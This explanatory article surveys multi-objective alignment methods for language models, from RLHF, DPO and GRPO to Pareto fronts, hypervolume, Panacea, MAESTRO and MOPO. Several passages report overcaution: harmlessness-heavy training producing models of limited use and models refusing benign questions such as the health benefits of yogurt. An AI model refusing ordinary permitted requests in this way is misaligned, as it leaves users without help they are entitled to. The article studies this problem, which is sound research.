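# Pareto-optimal methods for balancing several alignment objectives in language models

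## Several objectives, one model: the basic ideas

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model towards several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, accuracy and brevity. A gain on one goal can mean a loss on another. Developers usually handle these conflicts by scoring each goal separately and training the model to maximise a weighted sum of the scores. Multi-objective optimisation also offers methods that can keep the scores separate and compare them as lists, so developers can decide later how much harmlessness a gain in helpfulness is worth. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, trace the field to operations research and list finance, engineering design and transport planning among its uses.

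An objective is an aspect of behaviour with its own score, such as helpfulness or response length. The reward vector of a response or model is the list of its scores. A policy is a language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

### Why the objectives conflict

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a user asking ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. It uses this example because the user's purpose is hard to tell from the wording. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing research for school or building explosives.

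Suppose a model could give four responses to a request, each with invented scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. Response A gives exact figures and a complete set-up, and scores (0.9, 0.2). Response B explains the principle and refers the user to the supplier's manual, and scores (0.5, 0.5). Response C withholds all figures and recommends hiring a professional, and scores (0.2, 0.9). Response D is B with half the explanation missing and one risky detail added, and scores (0.4, 0.4). Whoever trains the model has to decide which response it should learn to give. A, B and C are each defensible, depending on who is asking.

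OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to training that maximises helpfulness within safety constraints, and it reports that both safety and helpfulness improved. So part of the conflict between the two came from crude training. The evidence on how much conflict remains after better training is uneven.

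*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early case of this problem, in which over-optimising for harmlessness produced models of greatly limited use. The harmlessness data showed models what to avoid but included no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

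Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict one step earlier, in the reward models that do the scoring. They trained 54 of these models, which predict which of two responses people would prefer, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The models trained only on harmlessness data picked the right response 98.67% of the time on test items where refusal was right, but just 5.76% of the time on companion items that only sound dangerous and should be answered.

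Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did not combine the strengths of the two specialist models. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got about 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a demanding standard, because two specialists with opposite leanings will between them get many items right, and the models are small (from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families). But the mixed models also frequently had lower plain accuracy than a specialist. Tanwar and Atanasova trace part of the interference to shared neurons. Nearly half of the neurons associated with helpfulness or harmlessness serve both, and copying in their activations from one specialist pushes a mixed model in the opposite direction from copying them in from the other.

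Safety is the best-studied source of conflict between objectives, but other values conflict too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. When twelve leading models answered the requests, at least one pair differed significantly in the value they favoured on more than 220,000 of them, and most of the twelve diverged on over 70,000. The requests were built to be hard, so these counts don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, but they suggest that developers have not converged on one correct trade-off.

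Some objectives conflict more than others. In *EvoPref* (2026), which used an evolutionary search to collect differently aligned versions of a model, helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.67. Honesty correlated at −0.31 with helpfulness and at 0.18 with harmlessness. A search that deliberately collects different trade-offs will tend to produce negative correlations, so the −0.67 probably overstates how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in general. The frontier can also be moved. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that most methods only choose compromises along a fixed frontier. Its own method rewrites training prompts so that each one engages several objectives, and raised the overall reward by 4.6% on average.

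### Reward models, RLHF, DPO and GRPO

Most of the work starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a compact outline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations. They then sample pairs of responses to each prompt and ask people which is better. A reward model r learns from these choices, usually on the assumption that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

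σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have drifted from the old ones. The coefficient β controls how strongly drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could start to produce kinds of text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

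The preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and someone has to choose a scale before adding scores from different reward models or plotting them on common axes, as in the firework example.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised reward is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is a loss for each pair of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

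L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]).

Lowering the DPO loss raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, most strongly where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. DPO saves compute because the model doesn't have to generate text during training. But it needs one preferred response per pair, and different objectives may favor different responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In one of its examples, a question about how to become a serial killer, the more complete response was judged more helpful but less harmless. Someone must decide which label to use before DPO can train on such a pair.

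Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the reinforcement learning and simplifies it. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaces that network with a comparison inside a group. The policy generates G responses to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), the reward model scores them, and response i receives the advantage

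Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. The KL penalty sits in the loss instead of in the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: it gives extra influence to prompts on which the responses hardly differ.

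If we add the two scores for each of the four firework responses with weights of one half, A and C get 0.55, B gets 0.50 and D gets 0.40. The group's mean is 0.50 and its standard deviation is about 0.061, so A and C both receive an advantage of about 0.82, B receives 0 and D receives about −1.63. Training reinforces the full instructions and the near-refusal equally because their weighted sums are the same, even though their individual scores differ. *GDPO* (2026) examines this loss of information in GRPO with several rewards and proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them.

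### Dominance, ranks and the front

Pareto dominance compares reward vectors without using weights. A vector u dominates a vector v if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ on every objective i and uⱼ > vⱼ on at least one objective j. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) defines dominance for quantities to minimise, so its inequalities are reversed here. In the firework example, B dominates D because B scores 0.5 on both objectives and D scores 0.4. A scores lower than D on harmlessness and C scores lower than D on helpfulness, so neither dominates D. None of A, B and C dominates another.

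The Pareto front is the set of reward vectors that no attainable outcome dominates. A, B and C form the front of this group of four, but they only approximate the front of all the responses a model could have written. For example, a fifth response at (0.6, 0.6) would dominate both B and D.

Non-dominated sorting extends the comparison to rank the whole group. It gives rank 1 to every response that no other response dominates, then removes those responses. Among the remaining responses, it gives rank 2 to those that no other dominates, and it continues this way until every response has a rank. Here A, B and C have rank 1 and D has rank 2.

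Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each objective, so stretching or shifting one scale doesn't change any ranks. This helps when the scores come from reward models with arbitrary zeros. However, dominance distinguishes poorly between responses, especially when there are many objectives. Suppose we add brevity as an objective, and D, being short, scores 0.9 on it while B scores 0.3. B no longer dominates D, and all four responses share rank 1. Emmerich and Deutz warn that the share of non-dominated points tends to rise rapidly as objectives are added.

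### Hypervolume

A developer can compare two sets of trade-offs using a quality indicator, which scores how good a whole set is with one number. The best-known indicator is the hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

Put helpfulness on the horizontal axis, harmlessness on the vertical one and the reference point at (0, 0). Each response then dominates the rectangle between the origin and its own point. The rectangles overlap, so one cannot simply add their areas. Cutting the region into vertical strips avoids double counting:

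- From helpfulness 0 to 0.2, C sets the height: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- From 0.2 to 0.5, B sets the height: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- From 0.5 to 0.9, only A reaches that far: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The hypervolume is 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.41. D adds nothing, since its rectangle lies wholly inside B's.

A point's contribution is the hypervolume of the set minus the hypervolume without that point. This example uses the front of only A, B and C, because D would fill part of the gap that B leaves. Without B, the strip between 0.2 and 0.5 drops to A's height of 0.2, and its area shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06. The total hypervolume falls to 0.32, so B contributes 0.09. By the same subtraction, A and C contribute 0.08 each.

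| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight sum | GRPO advantage from the sum | Dominance rank | Contribution to the front's hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −1.63 | 2 | 0 |

The hypervolume indicator is popular because it is strictly monotonic. Suppose two sets, A and B, differ, and neither contains points dominated by others in the same set. If for every point in A there is a point in B at least as good on all objectives, then B always has the larger hypervolume. According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), only indicators based on hypervolume have this property. However, a larger hypervolume does not prove that a set is better in this sense. Alignment researchers use the measure mostly to evaluate finished work.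 For example, *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports the hypervolume of a front of models, along with the front's spread and its distance from a reference front.

### What guides the search, and when preferences enter

Methods differ in what guides them, and many use weights. A preference vector, whose entries sum to 1, sets how much each objective matters, and the method maximises the weighted sum or another formula that uses the weights to combine the objectives into one number. The evolutionary algorithm MOEA/D does this for many preference vectors at once and shares solutions between problems with similar weights. Weighted sums cannot always reach the whole front. In the firework example, no choice of weights gives B the highest sum.

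Gradient-based methods compute the direction of parameter change that improves each objective fastest, then combine these directions into one step. They typically end at a Pareto-stationary point, a setting of the parameters from which no small step improves all objectives at once. Every Pareto-optimal setting is Pareto-stationary, but the converse is not true. Chen and colleagues favour gradients for neural networks because population-based search works poorly with billions of parameters. Evolutionary methods for language models therefore need to search over something smaller than the full set of parameters.

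Dominance can directly determine which candidates a search keeps. NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, pools its old and new candidates, sorts them into layers by rank, and keeps the best layers. When only part of a layer fits, it keeps the candidates with the most empty space around them. An indicator can also guide selection. SMS-EMOA adds one candidate at a time, then removes the candidate in the worst layer that contributes the least hypervolume.

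The choice of guide matters even with four responses. If only three can be kept, both algorithms discard D. If only two can be kept, NSGA-II discards B, because it always keeps the extremes of a layer. SMS-EMOA keeps B and discards A or C, because B's contribution is larger by 0.01. With a more distant reference point, it would discard B instead.

Methods also differ in when people state their preferences, and Emmerich and Deutz distinguish three approaches. In an a-priori method, the decision maker fixes the preferences before the search, typically as weights, and gets one solution. An a-posteriori method searches for a range of trade-offs without using preferences, and the decision maker chooses after seeing what is attainable. In an interactive method, the decision maker gives feedback at several points to guide the search.

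The two distinctions are independent of each other. A method that uses weights is a priori if the developer picks one preference vector and trains one model, and a posteriori if the developer trains ten models with ten vectors and lets customers choose. For language models, the timing mainly affects how much training is needed and who makes the choice. Fixing the weights in advance takes one training run, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give harmlessness before seeing how it affects the model. Choosing later requires many models, or one model that can adjust its behavior to different preferences.

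### A response, a training example or a whole model

Alignment papers apply the term Pareto-optimal to responses, training examples and models, and these uses are easy to confuse. A response is Pareto-optimal if no other response to the same prompt dominates it. In practice, each response is compared with only a handful of sampled responses.

Training examples are compared with others in the same data set. B is a good example to learn from when the alternative is D, because B is better on both objectives. From a pair made up of A and C, a model learns opposite lessons depending on the label. Choosing only non-dominated examples does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal model, because the model may imitate them badly, or the examples may all resemble A and leave the harmless end of the front empty.

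A model is Pareto-optimal if no other attainable policy dominates it. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) defines dominance between policies using scores averaged over many prompts and responses. Because of this averaging, a policy that alternates randomly between two responses can dominate one that always gives a third, even if neither of the two responses dominates the third. For example, a policy that always gives response B scores (0.5, 0.5) on helpfulness and harmlessness. A policy that chooses between A and C with equal probability averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness, so it dominates the first policy.

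Few developers would want to ship the coin-tosser, which answers the same question with full instructions for one user and a near-refusal for the next. Real models can behave similarly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that changes the apparent intent of a request while keeping the task the same, found models that seem safe on average but change their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. It concludes that such failures do not reduce to a single trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

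A front at the level of models needs many policies, but one network can provide them all. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a network that takes the desired trade-off as part of its prompt, so each preference vector yields a different policy, plotted as its own point. They report the best front on most of their tasks, from a single training run. This result concerns the policies' average scores, so the network could still give some users response D.

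## Fixed weights and models that take weights as input

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual weighted-sum objective in full. For a preference vector w, training looks for the policy π with the highest average value of

w·r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where w·r is the weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ. This is the RLHF objective with the weighted sum in place of the single reward, so the solution has the same form: the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(w·r(x, y)/β).

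Reward models have no natural zero, but Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Panacea* that shifting any reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the best policy. Scale does matter, because doubling all the scores from the harmlessness model has the same effect as doubling its weight. A weight of 0.5 therefore means little until one knows how widely each model's scores vary.

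Ordinary RLHF with a single "which is better?" label also weights the objectives, although nobody chooses the weights. Suppose two people each label half the data. They agree on which responses are more helpful and which are more harmless, but one puts 90% of the weight on helpfulness and the other puts 90% on harmlessness. Zhong and colleagues show that training then optimizes for the average of their weights, 50–50, which neither wanted.

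### One training run per weight vector

The simplest approach is to train a separate model for each w. If all the weights are positive, training is perfect, and there is no KL penalty, then each model is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a larger weighted sum.

The drawback is that training a model for each weighting takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 GPU hours to train eleven such models from Llama 2 7B, covering two objectives in steps of 0.1. The number of weightings grows quickly with more objectives. Even with coarser steps of 0.2, there are 21 preference vectors for three objectives and 126 for five.

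Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, makes each run cheaper by extending DPO. It needs preference pairs for one objective, say helpfulness, and a reward model for each of the others. With harmlessness as the only other objective, the loss for a pair in which people found y⁺ more helpful than y⁻ is

L = −log σ( (β/w₁) · [log ρ(y⁺) − log ρ(y⁻)] − (w₂/w₁) · [r₂(x, y⁺) − r₂(x, y⁻)] ).

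Here ρ(y) is π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), w₁ is the weight on helpfulness, and w₂ and r₂ are the weight and reward for harmlessness. With w₁ = 1 and no second bracket, this is the DPO loss. The second bracket corrects for how the two responses differ in harmlessness.

In the firework example, responses A (0.9, 0.2) and C (0.2, 0.9) have the same weighted sum when the weights are equal. People pick A as the more helpful with probability σ(0.9 − 0.2) = σ(0.7), or about 67%. A is also 0.7 less harmless, so the correction adds 0.7 inside the σ. Over many such labels, the loss is lowest when the total inside the σ is 0.7, which the correction already supplies. Training therefore leaves the relative probability of A and C unchanged, as it should for a tie, even though most labels favour A.

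Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on long-form question answering and on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its Pareto fronts matched or beat those from reinforcement learning while using about a third of the computation. MODPO trains the harmlessness reward model only once but still requires a separate language model for each preference vector.

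### Averaging the parameters of trained models

Rewarded soups, another method from 2023, needs only one training run per objective. The developer trains one model purely on helpfulness and another purely on harmlessness, both from the same starting model, then takes a weighted average of their parameters: θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂. Changing the trade-off only requires averaging again with new weights, without further training.

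Such experts can be combined exactly by using their probabilities instead of their parameters. Expert i gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each expert's probability to the power wᵢ and multiplying the results gives a product proportional to π₀ · exp(w·r/β), which is the best policy for the weighted sum. Multi-objective decoding, a method from 2024, approximates this one token at a time, but it has to run all the experts for every token.

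Averaging parameters has no such guarantee, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample with three objectives and three responses, each of which scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the others. For weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has logits (log-probabilities before normalising) that rise in steps of 1/3. In the paper's two-layer network, mixing the three experts in proportions λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ produces logits of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². Those logits can rise in steps of 1/3 only if the proportions add up to at least 1.39, but they must add up to 1. The network is contrived, so the example proves that a soup can miss the best policy, but not that soups of real models miss it by much.

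A comparison by Lee and colleagues suggests that soups don't reach the best achievable trade-offs. Bone Soups, a later variant, trains each expert on an uneven mixture of the objectives (70–30 in this comparison) instead of a single one. It raised the hypervolume on BeaverTails from 8.79 to 9.48, but the front collapsed at some mixtures, including the 60–40 split that the original paper had suggested as optimal.

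### Panacea: one model for every preference vector

Panacea trains a single model that takes the preference vector as input. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each matrix W₀ of the original network and learns a small correction to it. In Panacea the correction has a part that all users share and a part that depends on w:

W = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ) + s · (w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + wₘaₘbₘᵀ).

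Training adjusts everything on the right-hand side of the equation except W₀ and w. Each objective has its own correction aᵢbᵢᵀ in every adapted matrix, scaled by the weight wᵢ. The scaling factor s keeps the preference weights from dominating the other coefficients, which are often below 0.01. When Zhong and colleagues fixed s by hand instead of learning it, every value they tried gave a much worse front. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random preference vector, inserts it into the network and improves the sum of the objectives weighted by that vector.

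On BeaverTails, with reinforcement learning starting from a Llama 1 model, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915, against 517 for rewarded soups. It also beat eleven separately trained models, which should have been an upper bound. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one trade-off helped the model with the others. In their largest test, with ten chat styles, including humorous, philosophical and sycophantic, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12, against 0.01 for rewarded soups.

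Lee and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They had no Panacea code that would run in their setting, so they reimplemented it and tuned its learning rate. On BeaverTails, their version had a hypervolume of 7.72, compared with 8.79 for rewarded soups. It also did worse than rewarded soups on two other pairs of objectives. Both teams used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, so the ranking probably depends more on implementation and tuning than on the ideas behind the two methods.

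### Training on the preferences that the model serves worst

Panacea draws its preference vectors from a distribution that stays fixed during training. Training therefore maximises an average over preference vectors, which can go up while some users get a worse model. Suppose 90% of the vectors are easy to serve and 10% are hard. One policy scores 0.9 on the easy vectors and 0.4 on the hard ones. Another scores 0.8 and 0.5. Training on the average picks the first policy, with 0.85 against 0.77, although it is worse for users with hard vectors, who get the lower score under both policies.

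Lee and colleagues prove more generally that if one policy's gain over another on the easy vectors equals its loss on the hard ones, it has the higher average whenever the hard vectors make up less than half of the total. This matters only if improving results for one group worsens them for the other. A model with unlimited capacity and training could serve each preference vector as well as a separate model would, but a real model shares its parameters and training time among all of them.

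Developers don't know in advance which weight vectors are hard, so they can't simply sample those more often. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed sampling distributions on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness. The distribution that favoured balanced vectors worked best for balancing harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for balancing humour against helpfulness.

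Their method, MAESTRO (October 2026), changes the distribution during training. It puts the preference vector in the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and solves

max over θ, min over α, of the average of w·J(θ, w) for w drawn from Dir(α).

J(θ, w) is the average reward vector of the model with parameters θ when the prompt contains w. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over weights that sum to 1. It has one number αᵢ per objective: raising one of them shifts the sampling towards that objective, and raising all of them concentrates it on balanced vectors. The part of the algorithm that chooses α is called the adversary, because it lowers the score that the rest of training raises. Each round has four steps:

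1. Draw eight prompts, each with its own preference vector from Dir(α), and generate a response to each.
2. Score each response on each objective by roughly where it ranks among the eight, and take the weighted sum. Using ranks keeps a reward model with large numbers from dominating.
3. Multiply each αᵢ by exp(−η·gᵢ), where η is a step size and gᵢ estimates how strongly the scores rise with log wᵢ. If responses do badly when objective i has a high weight, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ grows.
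4. Draw 64 new prompts with preference vectors from the updated distribution, and train the model with PPO on the ordinary weighted rewards.

The adversary could pick the single worst preference vector each round, but a distribution over vectors changes more smoothly, since the worst vector might jump from one end of the range to the other between rounds.

One weakness is that the adversary responds to low scores even when training can't improve them. Some preference vectors may score badly even under the best possible policy, and extra training on those is wasted. Comparing each score with what a dedicated model could achieve would avoid this, but would require training the dedicated models.

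The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Rewards-in-Context is an earlier single-model method that puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model by supervised fine-tuning. The last column gives each method's weighted score at the preference vector where it performs worst.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Worst weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
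| One run per weight vector | 11 | 101.94 | front plotted only | not given |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

The gain in the last column, which the method was built to achieve, is large. The worst score for humour and helpfulness also rose, from 0.67 with Bone Soups to 1.08. In the plots, MAESTRO matched or beat the eleven separate models.

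Most of the saving in GPU hours comes from training one model for one pass over the data, rather than from the adversary. When Lee and colleagues replaced the adversary with fixed distributions, the front got only modestly worse for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it worsened much more for humour and helpfulness.

The method also did little for summarisation, where the objectives were a summary's quality and its faithfulness to the original post. MAESTRO and Bone Soups had nearly the same hypervolume (1.478 and 1.470), and Bone Soups had the better worst-case score. The quality and faithfulness rewards had a rank correlation of only −0.19, compared with about −0.65 for harmlessness and helpfulness, so there was hardly any trade-off for the adversary to exploit.

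A preference vector can only trade off what the reward models measure, so a model can also score well while behaving badly. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues found that models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second reward model, kept out of training, penalised them. The problem affected every method they tested.

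### Can weights reach the whole front?

All of these methods, at least in their standard forms, maximise weighted sums during training, so the standard objection to weighted sums applies. Chen and colleagues write that maximising a weighted sum can reach only the convex part of a front, where it bulges outwards. Where a front curves inwards, this approach reaches only its ends.

The firework example has such a front. If helpfulness gets weight w and harmlessness gets 1 − w, A scores 0.2 + 0.7w and C scores 0.9 − 0.7w, while B scores 0.5 for any w. The better of A and C always scores at least 0.55, so no weights select B. On a plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C.

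Tchebycheff scalarisation can select B. It measures how far each outcome falls short of an ideal point on each objective, then selects the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, A and C each fall short by 0.8 on their worse objective and B falls short by 0.5, so B is selected.

But the objection holds only if the model must settle on one response. A policy that chooses between A and C with equal probability has average scores of (0.55, 0.55), so it dominates B. If the objectives are average scores, B is not on the Pareto front, and the weighted sum should not select it.

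Zhong and colleagues turn this into a general proof. If a coin that lands heads with probability p decides which of any two policies answers, the average reward vector is p times the first policy's plus 1 − p times the second's. Every point on the straight line between two attainable reward vectors is therefore attainable, so the attainable set is convex. Every point on the Pareto front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. A language model can mix two policies by itself, for example by starting half its responses with "Sure" and half with "Sorry" and continuing each accordingly.

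The proof assumes that the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and that training finds the best policy for every preference vector. Zhong and colleagues call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for a frozen network with a small trainable correction. Lee and colleagues call closure under mixing "an idealization" for any single network, and claim only that their method can find the points that are optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives.

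A network of fixed size can represent only some policies, and it may be unable to represent a random mixture of two of them. The set of attainable objective values can then be non-convex, with Pareto-optimal points that no weighted sum of the objectives finds. A developer can fill in the non-convex regions by keeping two models and sending each request to one of them at random. This needs no further training, but it doubles the storage and makes behaviour inconsistent between requests.

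Even when a trade-off is optimal under some weighting, using that weighting may not reliably produce it. In the firework example, any weight on helpfulness above 0.5 gives A and any weight below 0.5 gives C. At exactly 0.5, A, C and every mixture of the two are tied, so no weight uniquely selects the 50–50 coin flip.

The KL penalty makes the trade-off change gradually with the weights. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C a third of the probability each, and β is 0.1. With equal weights, the best penalised policy gives A and C 38% each and B 23%, for average scores of (0.54, 0.54). Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.6 changes the scores to (0.71, 0.37). The equal-weight scores are slightly lower than the (0.55, 0.55) possible without the penalty, and Lee and colleagues count this loss as a source of error in their own guarantee.

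The penalty also complicates the proof. Zhong and colleagues average the objectives over the two results of the coin flip, but a language model has a single blended probability for each response, and the KL divergence depends on that blend. In RLHF this helps the proof, because the divergence of a blend is never larger than the average of the two divergences. With DPO, the blend's loss can be higher than the average of the two losses, so the same argument doesn't prove the result.

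Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, a 2025 method that puts the preference weights in the prompt and trains with DPO on pairs labelled by the weighted sum. In their set-up, the model gave nearly the same trade-off whatever weights were in the prompt, and longer training barely spread out the front. The original experiments, which trained all the parameters of a larger model, produced a wider range of trade-offs. The problem in the reproduction was imperfect optimisation, since training did not get the model to respond to the weights, and the shape of the front had little to do with it.

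There is little direct evidence about dents in real fronts. Zhong and colleagues found smooth convex fronts and take this as support for their theory, but a method that maximises weighted sums would tend to find convex fronts even if the true front had dents. Their comparison with Tchebycheff scalarisation is more useful, because that method can find points inside a dent. In two experiments with DPO, Tchebycheff scalarisation had hypervolumes of 0.317 and 0.334, against 0.322 and 0.337 for weighted sums. This suggests there was probably no large dent, although Chen and colleagues note that the Tchebycheff objective is not smooth and is slow to optimise, which may have lowered its hypervolumes.

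**Consistent behaviour.** The objection is strongest when the developer dislikes the coin flip itself. Average scores do not capture a preference for shipping B instead. Tchebycheff scalarisation of those averages would not help, because the coin flip beats B by that measure too.

Changing the scores does help. If training uses the square root of each score, the equal-weight sum is 0.70 for A and C and 0.71 for B. A coin flip between A and C still averages 0.70, so B scores highest under an ordinary weighted sum. The square root works because it makes a very low score on one objective harder to offset with a high score on the other. Reward models learn which responses people prefer, but those preferences don't settle whether the raw score or its square root better measures harm. Much of the argument about weighted sums is about this choice.

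### Minimum levels instead of weights

Weights are also hard to choose. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even imply. Some methods estimate a user's weights from comparisons, and others adjust the weights during training. Their own method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective and sets a minimum level for each of the others:

maximise E[p(y ≻ y′)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[qₖ(y ≻ y′)] ≥ bₖ for every secondary objective k.

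Here y is the model's response and y′ is a response from a comparison policy. The function p gives the probability that people prefer y to y′ on the primary objective, and qₖ gives that probability for secondary objective k. The minimum level is bₖ, and τ has the same role as β. MOPO learns from preference pairs and needs no reward models.

A minimum level is easier to explain to a colleague than a weight, but it applies only to the average across responses. Suppose a developer requires harmlessness of at least 0.5 in the firework example. If the model must always give the same response, the best choice is B. If it can randomise, it can give A with probability 4/7 and C otherwise. This also averages 0.5 on harmlessness and raises helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6, but the model then gives out full instructions 57% of the time.

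The solution to MOPO's problem turns out to be a weighted sum as well. The best policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp( (p(y) + λ₁q₁(y) + … + λₖqₖ(y)) / τ ),

where p(y) and q(y) are averages over the comparison responses. The primary objective has weight 1 and each secondary objective has a weight λ that training finds. The weight goes up while the objective is below its minimum and comes down when there is room to spare. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that methods based on one combined reward cannot recover the full front. Their own formula weakens that argument: for policies free to take any probabilities, a minimum level selects the same policy as some set of weights.

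Their toy experiment shows where the two approaches do differ. A model receives a number x between 0 and 1 and answers with a number y in the same range, and two formulas score the answer. The experiment compares a DPO policy trained on labels from a weighted sum of the scores with a direct search for the best y that meets a minimum level. The search came close to the true Pareto front, but the DPO policy missed large parts of it.

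The experiment uses two pairs of formulas. In the first, the rewards are eˣ + √y − y and −sin x − y². Both are concave in y, so the front has no dent, and varying the weights from 0 to 1 could trace all of it. The second pair is (x + y)² and log[(1 + x)/(1 + y)]. Both are convex in y, so a weighted sum always picks y = 0 or y = 1, and only the minimum level can select an answer in between. But randomising between 0 and 1 beats those in-between answers. For x = 0, the answer y = 0.5 scores (0.25, −0.41), while answering 1 about 58% of the time and 0 otherwise scores (0.58, −0.41) on average. The minimum level therefore has an advantage here only for someone who needs a single fixed answer.

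MOPO's practical algorithm departs from the formula in two ways. First, it applies the minimum to a pessimistic estimate of qₖ, which it gets by reweighting the data against the policy within a set limit. This is because estimates from a finite dataset contain errors, so a policy whose estimated qₖ meets the minimum can still miss it in use. Second, because developers rarely know a sensible value for bₖ, the algorithm resets it at regular intervals to a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the model had reached. The minimum can therefore drift downwards, and a developer with a hard safety requirement would have to hold bₖ constant instead.

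Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on five language models, from the small phi-1.5 to Llama 3.1 8B. With Zephyr 7B, MOPO scored 0.53 on helpfulness and 0.51 on harmlessness, while MODPO scored 0.35 and 0.33. The strongest rival was PARM, a 2025 method that steers a model at run time with a reward model that takes the preference vector as input. It scored 0.45 and 0.48. With Mistral 7B, PARM scored higher than MOPO on helpfulness (0.48 to 0.45) and the same on harmlessness (0.47). With phi-1.5, the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

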